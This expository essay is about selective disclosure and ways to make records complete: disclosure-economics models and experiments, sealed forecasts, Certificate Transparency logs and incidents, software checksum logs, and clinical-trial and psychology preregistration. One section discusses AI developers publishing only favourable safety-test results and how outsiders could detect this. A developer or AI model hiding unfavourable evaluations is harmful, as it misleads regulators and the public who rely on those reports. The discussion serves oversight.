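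In Milgrom's model, when the buyer can take in only a few of the items, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything the salesman left out is no better than the worst item he showed.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In the explanation that later economists took up, investors don't know whether the manager has any news to give. Suppose, in Grossman's apple example, that every number of apples is equally likely and buyers think there is an even chance that the seller never counted them. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a low count or never counted, so the box sells as if it held about 41 apples, and any seller who has counted 41 or fewer gains by keeping quiet.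 Even if buyers are 90% sure that the seller counted, the unravelling stops well before the bottom, and sellers with 23 or fewer still keep quiet.

Someone who reveals one correct sealed forecast is in the same position as the manager in Dye's model. If she says nothing about 21 other forecasts, readers can't treat her silence as bad news, because for all they know she never made any others.

Readers who cannot see how much research someone did can sometimes infer it from how much he had reason to do. In Henry's *Disclosure of research results* (2009), a biased researcher chooses how much evidence to gather and can then report it selectively. When nobody can observe his effort, he has to do more research than he otherwise would, and in equilibrium he publishes all of it. If readers expect a company to run 100 trials and it publishes 60, they will suspect that it hid 40 bad ones, so it might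 as well run all 100. The company is worse off, but the public may gain from the extra research, and a law forcing disclosure could do harm by removing the pressure to do it. In other cases Henry identifies, the researcher does withhold evidence, and mandatory disclosure is more attractive. The reasoning helps with expensive research such as drug trials, where cost limits how much anyone would plausibly do. A sealed forecast costs almost nothing, so readers have no sensible way to estimate how many someone made.

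*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) also models someone who learns in secret, but it gives her a way to prove something about her overall view. In one example, she can show a certificate only if everything she has learned makes a favourable outcome at least 50% likely. If her audience took the certificate to mean the outcome was 80% likely, she could secretly switch to a weaker investigation that reaches the 50% threshold more often. So the audience reads it as exactly 50%. This result depends on the certificate reflecting everything she knows, which a single selected hit does not do.

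People are less suspicious than these models assume. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of a simple version of the game. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested selective disclosure on 414 students in New York. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. One player, the sender, saw the urn's colour and a sample of its balls, and could show some of them to another player, the receiver, who estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this estimate was, and receivers earned more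 the more accurate it was.

When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance that the urn was red at 0.82 on average, almost exactly right. When the sender had drawn 50 balls and could show one, an A was almost no evidence for red, since even the yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time. If every sender had simply shown the best ball, the right answer would have been 0.50, but receivers put it at 0.64.

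A minority of senders avoided showing good balls from the yellow urn, even though this cost them money, which made the evidence better than the theory predicted. Receivers were still too trusting. For messages of equal quality, their guesses fell by 17 points out of 100 when the number of balls the sender had seen rose from one to 50, but the senders' behaviour justified a drop of 26. These receivers also knew how many balls the sender had seen, while readers of a sealed forecast lack the equivalent information.

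### A developer reports its safety tests

Under the unravelling argument, a seller discloses everything because buyers assume the worst about anything left out. This works for apples because a buyer can open the box. It is harder to apply to an AI developer that publishes only some of its safety test results. To check a test score, outsiders need the same version of the model, the same questions and the same settings, and the developer may have tested an internal version that it never released.

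A developer may also have a good reason to stay silent. Publishing exactly how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and detailed methods can be useful to competitors. When some developers have such reasons, Dye's argument applies, and outsiders can't easily tell them from a developer hiding poor results.

It is hard for outsiders to know how many tests a developer has run, because testers try different prompts and model versions and can stop when they like. A developer that reports only its best score after many attempts is like someone who seals 22 predictions and reveals only the one that came true. Outsiders can expect a large company to have run some tests for, say, hacking ability, so if it publishes nothing on the subject, they can reasonably treat that as bad news. But they can't make the same inference about a fifteenth attempt that they have no reason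 to think exists.

Unlike apple buyers, who agree that more apples are better, readers of AI test results can disagree about which results are good. A test showing that a model can break into computers is bad news to a regulator but may be good news to a security firm thinking of buying it, so readers can't always tell which results the developer would want to hide. Unravelling also needs readers who punish silence. Customers who choose a model for its price or skill won't, which leaves regulators, investors and large buyers to do so.

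Forcing developers to publish a fixed number of results would do little to prevent selective reporting. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, senders with 50 balls already showed nearly as many as they were allowed to. Their advantage came from choosing which balls to show, and a rule requiring them to show three would not have changed that. Similarly, a developer required to publish three safety tests could run fifty and choose which three to publish.

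Making every test observable is not always better, either. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a decision maker who must choose whether to withdraw a product, and a tester with a lower safety standard. Hidden testing helps the tester only if the decision maker is already inclined to keep the product, and under some conditions both do better than with observable testing.

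### Making the record complete

Readers need to know how many claims were sealed and what to assume about those that stay closed. The simplest convention is to count every unopened claim as a miss. In the earlier example of the skilled forecaster and the guesser, each miss multiplies the odds of skill by 4/9. If Moreau is known to have sealed 22 forecasts and opens 13 hits, the odds favour skill by nearly 9 million to 1. If she opens only one hit, they favour guessing by about 4 million to 1. When the total was unknown, that single hit slightly favoured skill.

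It is hard to get a trustworthy total of someone's sealed forecasts. Moreau could state hers publicly each time she posts a hash: "This is the only forecast I have sealed about AI." This takes almost no effort, and a false statement would be riskier than keeping quiet because somebody might expose it, but nobody can verify that the statement is true.

Numbering the seals in sequence is a little stronger. She would write a number and the previous hash beside each hash, so anyone who saw number 22 would know to ask about the other 21, and she could not drop one unnoticed. The number has to be visible from the start, because if it were inside the sealed text, she could seal ten different forecasts, each labelled "number 1", and open only the one that came true. Even with visible numbers, she could keep a second sequence somewhere else.

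Using one public identity makes that harder, particularly if it is a professional name that took years to build, but she could still use a pseudonym or ask friends to post for her. A single identity also doesn't stop the audience from being selective. If a thousand people each seal one forecast with a 10% chance of success, about a hundred will be right, and journalists may interview only them. Each of the hundred can truthfully say they made only one forecast and it was right. Only a list covering everybody would reveal the other 900 or so, much as investors need to know about the funds a company closed before judging the one it advertises.

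A fixed reveal date stops a forecaster from waiting until a claim looks good. In *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, a LessWrong thread, one user proposed publicly promising to reveal a prediction after a set number of years. Another observed that it is easy to be accurate if you only decrypt your good predictions. A forecaster can still break the promise or claim to have lost the salt, so a lost salt should count as a miss.

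Participants in the thread also discussed time-lock encryption, which keeps a text unreadable until a certain date and then lets anyone open it. One way to build it is to split the key among several holders, but they might collude or take bribes to open the text early. The reveal is also automatic, so Moreau's description of an escape method would become public in 2028 even if it were still dangerous.

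Revealing failures along with successes is the most informative remedy, but forecasters who care about their reputation have an obvious reason to avoid it. It can also be impossible when the failed forecasts contain dangerous details. In that case, Moreau could use a public random number, drawn after the deadline, to select five of her 22 forecasts that she must show to a trusted reader. A random sample would be much better evidence of her record than five she picked herself, but she would need to have published the full numbered list beforehand.

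A third party could instead hold all the texts. It could confirm that Moreau deposited 22, report how many came true, and point out that two contradict each other, without publishing any of them. But the keeper might leak the texts, profit from reading them or go out of business. It can also count only what people deposit. The French Academy of Sciences keeps a register of its sealed notes, but nobody came back for the ones on N-rays.

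A user in the LessWrong thread pointed out that someone relying on sealed letters can write ten with different predictions and burn the ones that fail. If nobody numbered or listed the letters at the start, even an honest author cannot later prove that hers was the only one.

### Sealing something that is not a forecast

Some people who post hashes object that they never meant to forecast anything. Suppose Moreau finds a flaw that nobody can fix and could take down a website. Drawing attention to it would only help attackers, so she seals an explanation. If the site later fails, she can prove that she understood the flaw beforehand, and engineers have a reason to take her explanation seriously. If it never fails, she has no reason to say anything, and it seems unfair to accuse her of hiding evidence.

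Whether her other seals matter depends on what she claims when she opens this one. If she claims only that she knew about the flaw by March 2026, they hardly matter, because engineers can examine her explanation on its merits. A correct mathematical proof is still correct if its author also sealed many wrong ones, and Hooke's law of elasticity holds even though he left two of his other anagrams unsolved.

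A sealed plan for a future emergency is a harder case. If Moreau follows such a plan and then reveals it, she shows that she had considered the emergency in advance, but not that she had settled on this plan, because she might have sealed four others with different instructions.

If she claims that the website's failure proves her good judgement about what would happen, she is asking for credit as a forecaster, and her unopened seals count against her. She can avoid confusion by writing "not a forecast" beside the hash when she posts it, though attackers can infer even from that label that she may be withholding something. Readers should then not treat the text as a forecast, even if it reads like a prediction that came true, because she would have kept it sealed if the prediction had failed.

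## Public logs that expose tampering

If all forecasters had to enter their claims in one public list that nobody could delete from, readers could count how many Moreau had made. Similar lists have recorded website certificates since 2013 and now hold billions of entries. Outsiders have used them to expose serious failings at one of the largest certificate companies. In another case, the evidence was in the lists for 18 months before anybody acted on it.

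A website certificate is a signed file that links a public key to the site it belongs to, such as google.com. When someone opens a secure page, the site sends its certificate and the browser checks that a company it trusts has signed it. These companies, called certificate authorities, are supposed to confirm that whoever requests a certificate controls the site. But any authority can sign a certificate for any site, so one careless or hacked authority endangers every site. Someone with a false certificate for google.com and control of part of a victim's connection can pose as Google and read the victim's email.

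### A breach with no list

Hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in June 2011. In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) counted 531 false certificates, for names that included Facebook, Skype and the CIA. DigiNotar's staff noticed 128 of them during a routine check on 19 July and revoked them, then found and revoked more over the next ten days. The company kept quiet, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticised it in *Operation Black Tulip* for not telling its customers or the authorities at once.

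The breach became public in late August, after Google's Chrome browser warned a user in Iran about a google.com certificate and the user posted about the warning on a forum. The certificate was seven weeks old. During August, requests to check whether it was still valid had come from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran.

The investigators could not find the Google certificate in DigiNotar's records, and the hackers had deleted parts of the log files, so nobody could be sure how many other false certificates existed. DigiNotar also ran a server that told browsers whether it had revoked a certificate. Following the normal rules for such servers, it replied "good" to any serial number it had no record of, including those of the forgeries. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the reply for unknown numbers to "revoked", and soon afterwards the company went bankrupt.

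### How a certificate log works

Google engineers responded with a list of certificates that the authorities don't control. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), a standard also known as RFC 6962, describes a public log that anyone can read and copy. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a draft, called a pre-certificate, to one or more logs. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually a day. The authority puts the timestamp in the finished certificate, where the browser can check it. To keep out spam, operators accept only entries that trace back to a known authority.

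Operators regularly combine all the entries into a Merkle tree, the structure that reduces a million files to one root. They then publish a signed tree head, which consists of the number of entries, the time, the root and the operator's signature. A log with eight entries has this tree:

```
                  root
               /        \
          1234            5678
         /    \          /    \
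       12      34      56      78
      /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
     1    2  3    4  5    6  7    8
```

Each label stands for a hash. The hash 34 covers the hashes 3 and 4, and the hash 1234 covers 12 and 34.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree, just as twenty hashes tied Moreau's file to the root of a million-entry tree. For entry 3, the operator supplies the hashes 4, 12 and 5678, which should produce the root in the signed tree head when combined with the hash of entry 3.

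A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose a checker saved the tree head when the log had six entries and the root was the hash of 1234 and 56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies the hashes 1234, 56 and 78. The checker combines 1234 with 56 and confirms that the result is the old root. She then combines 56 with 78 to get 5678, combines 1234 with 5678, and confirms that the result is the new root. Because the same hashes 1234 and 56 went into both calculations, the first six entries must be the same in both trees. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the hash 1234 would have changed, and no single value for that hash could produce both roots.

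Without a precaution, an operator could join hashes 3 and 4 end to end and present the result as an entry, since hashing it gives 34. Laurie and colleagues prevent this by putting one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair before hashing.

Both proofs stay small as the log grows. A tree with 30 levels can hold 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) entries, so an inclusion proof for a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

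These proofs show that the list is complete and unaltered, but not whether an entry ought to be there. For example, only Google knows which certificates Google asked for. Laurie and colleagues therefore rely on monitors, which are people or companies that download every new entry and look for names they care about.

### Symantec

On 14 September 2015 a brand of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, signed a pre-certificate for google.com that nobody at Google had requested. Google found it in the logs, and Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced it four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. Symantec had created it during an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think anyone had used it against its users.

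Symantec reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the site owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, replied that Google had found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for site names that nobody had registered. The testing had gone on since 2009, according to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's failures kept by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Google then announced that Chrome would expect every certificate Symantec issued from June 2016 to be in a log. Until then, Chrome had required this only for a premium type of certificate.

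In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs and publicly reported roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities. Some came from CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to issue certificates under its name. The investigation confirmed 127 faulty certificates. CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides.

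Symantec had relied on professional auditors to supervise its partners, but this gave it little protection. CrossCert had narrowed its own audit to save money, which Symantec did not notice until 2017, and another partner had used an unlicensed auditor. The logs worked better partly because Ayer could read them without anyone's permission, and because neither Symantec nor CrossCert could decide what he looked at.

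Google announced in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) that it would punish Symantec by eventually rejecting every certificate from its old system. Chrome stopped accepting the older ones in April 2018 and the rest that October, and Mozilla announced a similar timetable for Firefox. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. The browser makers allowed more than a year because site owners who had done nothing wrong needed time to replace their certificates.

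All of these were cases of carelessness, and nobody has shown that an attacker used Symantec's certificates, so they do not prove that logs would catch another DigiNotar. There is good reason to expect that they would, because a hacker who wanted Chrome to accept a false google.com certificate today would have to get it logged first. Google could then see it within about a day, though nobody can count the attacks this has deterred.

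### Fina

Cloudflare, an internet company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. All twelve were in the public logs. Fina revoked several within minutes, but left others valid for weeks or months.

A post on the forum Hacker News drew attention to the faulty Fina certificates on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's official channel for security flaws, but staff misjudged both reports. On 3 September, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a public mailing list run by Mozilla, described three certificates that were still valid. Cloudflare's engineers replied within the hour. Other readers of the list soon found more faulty Fina certificates, including one for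 an address belonging to the software company Oracle.

Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, because it operates certificate logs and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company says it "failed three times". Its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses, it had no good way to filter the huge number of legitimate certificates for its own names, and because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its sites.

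Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. The software that looks up websites mostly doesn't check whether a certificate is in a log, so these certificates would have worked just as well if Fina hadn't logged them. Fina said an error had occurred while staff were entering addresses "and as such they were published", but Cloudflare pointed out that publishing them was the one thing Fina had done right.

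The case also shows that the consequences of exposure depend on who can punish the issuer. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software had never trusted Fina, so their makers had no trust to withdraw. Mozilla's representative on the mailing list could only say that an incident report from Fina would be "extremely beneficial". Windows did trust Fina, and Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it. The blog Unmitigated Risk estimated that Fina had about 201 unexpired certificates and argued that this was far too few to justify Microsoft's trust. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

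### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can still show different logs to different people. Suppose a government forces the operator of the eight-entry log to help it spy. The operator shows the victims a tree in which entry 8 is a false google.com certificate, and shows everyone else a tree in which entry 8 is harmless. The first seven entries are the same in both, so each group gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Google reads every entry in the harmless tree and finds nothing wrong.

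The trick leaves evidence, because the operator has now signed two different roots for a log of eight entries. Anyone who holds both tree heads can prove the fraud to anyone else. The operator can also never merge the two versions, since no later tree could be consistent with both. It therefore has to keep showing each victim the false version for as long as that person uses the log.

It is difficult to get both tree heads to the same person. Laurie and colleagues proposed in 2013 that everyone who uses a log should "gossip", or exchange tree heads, and left the details for a later document. Ayer later built a tool for this, according to Böck (2017) in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*. But gossip raises a privacy problem, because a browser that asks about a particular certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling still had no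 solution in the successor standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162). They concede that a misbehaving log can get around the checks and that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Many browsers reduce the risk by requiring timestamps from at least two logs, so that an attacker has to corrupt both.

A stronger defence uses witnesses, independent organisations that countersign tree heads. Each witness stores only the last tree head it signed for a log, which takes a few dozen bytes, and doesn't read the entries. When the operator publishes a new tree head, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new tree extends the old one. Browsers or other programs ignore any tree head without enough countersignatures. Surety's hashes in the *New York Times* serve the same purpose, since every reader sees the same newspaper.

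A tree head must need signatures from more than half of the witnesses. If there are five witnesses and the threshold is three, two conflicting tree heads need six signatures, so at least one witness must have dishonestly signed both. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, at least four would have to be dishonest. But with ten witnesses and a threshold of five, the operator could show one version to five honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining five, and both versions would get enough signatures. The witnesses must also be separate organisations, because one organisation running several witnesses could have them all sign both versions. The LessWrong readers had a similar weakness, since they might all have been one person's spare accounts.

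Witnesses would have made no difference in the Fina case, because somebody still has to read the list even when witnesses ensure that everybody sees the same one.

### Logs for software

Software developers have adopted the same design because they also face silent editing. Most programs include code that other people published online under a version number. If a developer replaces version 1.4 of a package with malicious code but keeps the number, anyone who downloads it afterwards gets code that differs from what reviewers checked.

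Go, a programming language developed at Google, has a checksum database to prevent this. The first time anybody requests a new version of a public package, the database records its hash in a public log. Go's standard tools look up that hash whenever they download a version for the first time, and stop with an error if the files do not match. They also store the latest tree head they have received and require a consistency proof for the next one. These checks run by default, so they protect programmers who don't know about them. The database doesn't help if a package was malicious from the start, because the log then contains the hash of the malicious version.

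Sigstore, a free service for signing software, uses a public log so that developers don't have to keep signing keys, which are often lost or stolen. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email address, and gets a certificate that links a new key to that account for ten minutes. She signs her program, the log records the signature and its time, and she can throw the key away. Years later, a user can confirm from the log that she signed during those ten minutes. She can also search the log for signatures in her name that she didn't make, but as with website certificates, this protects her only if she checks.

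### Who could refuse

Certificate Transparency worked mainly because browser makers could refuse certificates that were not in a log. Certificate authorities had little reason of their own to publish a list of their mistakes. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome has required logging for every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Red Hat's *Certificate Transparency and HTTPS* explains that visitors to a site that breaks this rule see a full-page warning, which businesses want to avoid. Browser makers have kept using their power over authorities, and in November 2024 Chrome and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established authority.

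Browser makers were in an unusually strong position to enforce logging. A certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, and the browser can check the log's signature in a fraction of a second. Only a few companies make the major browsers, so they could agree on a policy. A site whose authority loses its trusted status can get a certificate elsewhere, so strict enforcement causes users little trouble. Google also had a direct interest, since both DigiNotar and Symantec had issued false certificates in its name.

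Nobody has that kind of control over claims about AI risk. The closest equivalents are journals, prize committees, funders and news editors, who could refuse to give credit for foresight unless the author had logged the forecast under her own name beforehand. Moreau could still post an unlogged forecast on social media, and plenty of people would believe her. A log of sealed forecasts would also be harder to monitor than a log of certificates, because its entries would be unreadable hashes. A monitor could count Moreau's entries, which would answer the sceptic's question about the other nineteen, but could not judge any forecast until she opened it.

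Governments, large customers, insurers and the cloud companies that rent computers to AI developers could each require developers to log their safety policies and test reports. Cloud companies are few, like browser makers, but several of them have invested in the developers they would be policing or sell competing models. Governments and insurers look like better candidates. A government could refuse to buy a model, and an insurer could refuse to cover it, unless every version of the developer's safety policy was in a public log with independent witnesses. This would be easy to check, and a developer that wanted the contract would have to comply. Smaller customers could then rely on the same log.

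Such a rule would catch backdating and silent editing, but it would do less about selective disclosure. A forger has to show a false certificate to the victim's browser, which can then reject it, whereas a developer can withhold a bad test result, and customers never get the chance to reject it. Catching that would require the developer to log each test before running it, and someone outside the company to notice if the result never appeared.

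## Registries in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have registered their trials publicly for about two decades, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear or if the paper reports something other than what was planned. Psychologists and economists have since adopted the practice. Several teams have compared registered and unregistered studies, which gives a rough idea of how much publishing dated plans changes what people report.

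Medicine needed such a list because selective disclosure was common. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, against 48% of those with negative results. Researchers can also report selectively within a single trial. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A team that tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated measures of health therefore has a 64% chance of finding a significant result on at least one. Trying different measures or analyses until one gives a significant result is called p-hacking. To guard against it, the team names a primary outcome in its registry entry, the one measure by which it will judge the drug.

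### How a trial registry works

The US government runs ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest trial registry, which grew out of a 1997 law. An entry lists the trial's purpose, design, locations, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. Investigators can change an entry while the trial is running, but the site keeps dated copies of earlier versions, so anyone can look up what the team had registered when the trial began.

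Many teams ignored the registry at first. Then the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include editors of the leading medical journals, announced that from 2005 its members would not consider a trial unless the team had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) calls this the main reason that registration spread. Like the browser makers who forced certificate authorities to use public logs, the editors could enforce their rule, because researchers need good journals to publish their trials. But somebody has to read a registry entry and compare it with the paper, whereas a browser checks a log's signature automatically.

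### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

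Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If those teams had been free to choose their main result afterwards, almost half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also tested some rival explanations. The later trials might have looked worse because they compared new drugs with good existing ones, but in both periods about 60% of trials used a placebo. The suppression of failed trials could not explain a fall in successes either. Two other explanations remained possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become much more involved in designing the trials. No early trial had been registered and every late one had, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around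 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin decline to call registration the cause.

The trials' dates are another reason for caution. Twelve of the 25 registered trials had started before the 1997 law created the registry, so those teams can only have registered partway through. Thirteen were published before 2005, so the editors' rule cannot explain their results. Large trials also tend not to show a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That is well below the rate for the heart trials of the 1980s and well above the rate for those of the 2000s, so registration probably explains part of the fall but not all of it.

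### Fifty-eight letters

If journals enforced registration, papers would report the outcomes registered for their trials. Goldacre and colleagues tested this on all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in the autumn of 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol, the full plan of the study, dated before the trial began. If they found none, they used the registry entry from before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, as the reporting standard CONSORT allows. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers.

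The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes (more than five per trial) that nobody had specified in advance, and did not identify them as new. The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials with an undeclared discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
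|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5, online |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Only one letter, to the *British Medical Journal*, got a paper's account of its outcomes corrected. The *New England Journal* did best on primary outcomes but reported fewer than half of the secondary ones. Its editors replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registry entry. Comparing them took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

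The *Journal of the American Medical Association* suggested that errors in registry entries were mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. It and the *New England Journal* both cited lack of space as the reason for leaving out planned outcomes, though their authors had found room for unplanned ones. The editors of *Annals* preferred protocols to registry entries, which they said were often outdated, but none of the five *Annals* trials in question had a public protocol from before the trial. When Goldacre's team asked for one, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* later began to require authors to submit protocols for publication, and told journalists it had already planned the change.

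The editors also made mistakes. In a hepatitis C trial, the team had registered as an outcome the number of patients clear of the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The paper instead reported the figure for the fourth week of treatment, and the *New England Journal* told reporters that the two were the same. The letter writers published all their working and learned of two errors among their 756 discrepancies.

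Some of the discrepancies may have been harmless. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any of them changed a trial's conclusion, and the editors of *Annals* argued that fixing outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". But an earlier review of 27 similar studies found that, in the typical study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Where reviewers could tell, the switch favoured significant results in half the trials. Goldacre and colleagues saw little sign of improvement since the 2005 rule. Outsiders could detect the switches only because the registry had kept the original outcomes, but journals were mostly unwilling to act on the outsiders' findings.

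### Registries for psychologists

Psychologists became interested in registration after the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published a series of experiments that seemed to show that people can see into the future. *Study preregistration* recounts that critics blamed the result on loose methods, then pointed out that much of ordinary psychology used the same ones. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes an earlier remedy from parapsychology. In the mid-1970s Martin Johnson, who edited the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, began reviewing studies before researchers collected any data. Wiseman and his colleagues found what they call circumstantial evidence that the journal's registered papers had relied less on questionable practices.

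Psychologists now mostly use the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free website run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, or AsPredicted, a simpler site that some psychologists set up. Both store a dated plan without reviewing it. A Registered Report is a type of journal article whose plan goes through peer review. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and that more than 300 journals now offer it. Authors submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, provided that the authors follow the plan.

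| System | What authors file | What happens to later changes | Whether a plan can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov | A standard form | The public can see the dated earlier versions | Rarely |
| OSF | A form or free text, in as much detail as they like | Authors can add updates, and the earlier versions stay visible; a withdrawn plan leaves a public notice | For up to four years |
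| AsPredicted | Answers to a short list of questions | Authors cannot edit an approved plan and can only file another | For ever |
| Registered Report | A full plan, reviewed by a journal | Only minor changes, with the editor's approval; public access to versions varies by journal | Not from the journal |

An AsPredicted plan that nobody publishes is much like one of Moreau's sealed forecasts, since nobody can tell how many others its author has.

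### Studies with a plan and without one

Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared Registered Reports with ordinary psychology papers. According to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), Scheel and colleagues searched for papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis", took a random sample of 152, and recorded whether the first hypothesis in each paper was supported. It was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

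A success rate of 96% is hard to believe, since psychologists would have to be right nearly every time and have enough participants to show it. But the gap between this rate and the rate in Registered Reports overstates the effect of registration. Scheel's team counted partial support as success, and many early Registered Reports repeated experiments whose results the new researchers had reason to doubt. The journal's promise to publish also removes the incentive to hide a failure, which registration alone does not do.

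To separate these effects, van den Akker's team left out Registered Reports. They took 193 psychology studies that had won a preregistration prize or badge and matched each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar work. The share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could have been due to chance. Preregistration was associated with better planning. Of the preregistered studies, 55% included a calculation of how many participants were needed, against 23% of the others, and their typical sample was nearly twice as large (216 people against 116).

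For preregistered studies, the team counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan, but for the others, which had no list of hypotheses, they counted nearly every result in the results section. This may have made unregistered papers look less successful than counting only their main claims would have. Two other studies that mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistration did find fewer positive results among registered studies, 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other. A weakness of all these comparisons is that people who choose to preregister may be more careful anyway.

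In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked directly for p-hacking in 15,992 test statistics from 314 papers on randomised experiments in 15 leading economics journals. Each statistic measures how far a result lies from zero in units of its own uncertainty, and 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold. If nobody selected results, roughly as many should fall just below 1.96 as just above it. An excess just above suggests that researchers kept adjusting their analyses until they crossed the threshold, or that journals rejected papers that fell short.

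Of the 314 papers, 83 came from preregistered studies, and these showed much the same pattern around the 5% significance threshold as the rest. But only 44 of the 83 had a pre-analysis plan, which details the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them. Papers with such a plan showed less sign of selection near the threshold. The American Economic Association's registry makes the plan optional and requires little other information, so a paper can truthfully cite a registration that barely limits its authors.

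Brodeur and colleagues can't distinguish p-hacking by authors from selection by journals, and their tests can't detect selection far from the significance threshold. The economists who wrote detailed plans may also have been more careful researchers. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might shrink if journals made plans compulsory, because some people might then write them grudgingly.

### Ways to game a registry

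The simplest trick is to register after seeing the results, since a registry's date shows when the author filed the plan but not whether she had already looked at the data. Brodeur and colleagues counted a study as preregistered if its authors had registered before the trial ended, and only 29 of the 83 had registered before it began. They had the same problem with their own plan, which they wrote after collecting the test statistics but, they say, before analysing them. Since they could not prove this, they asked readers to treat their study as exploratory.

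The problem is smaller in a drug trial, because hospitals and ethics committees know when the first patient enrolled. When the data already exist, there may be nobody outside the research team who knows when the analysis was done. Registered Reports offer some protection, because reviewers usually ask for changes to the design, and an author who had secretly run the study would have to run it again.

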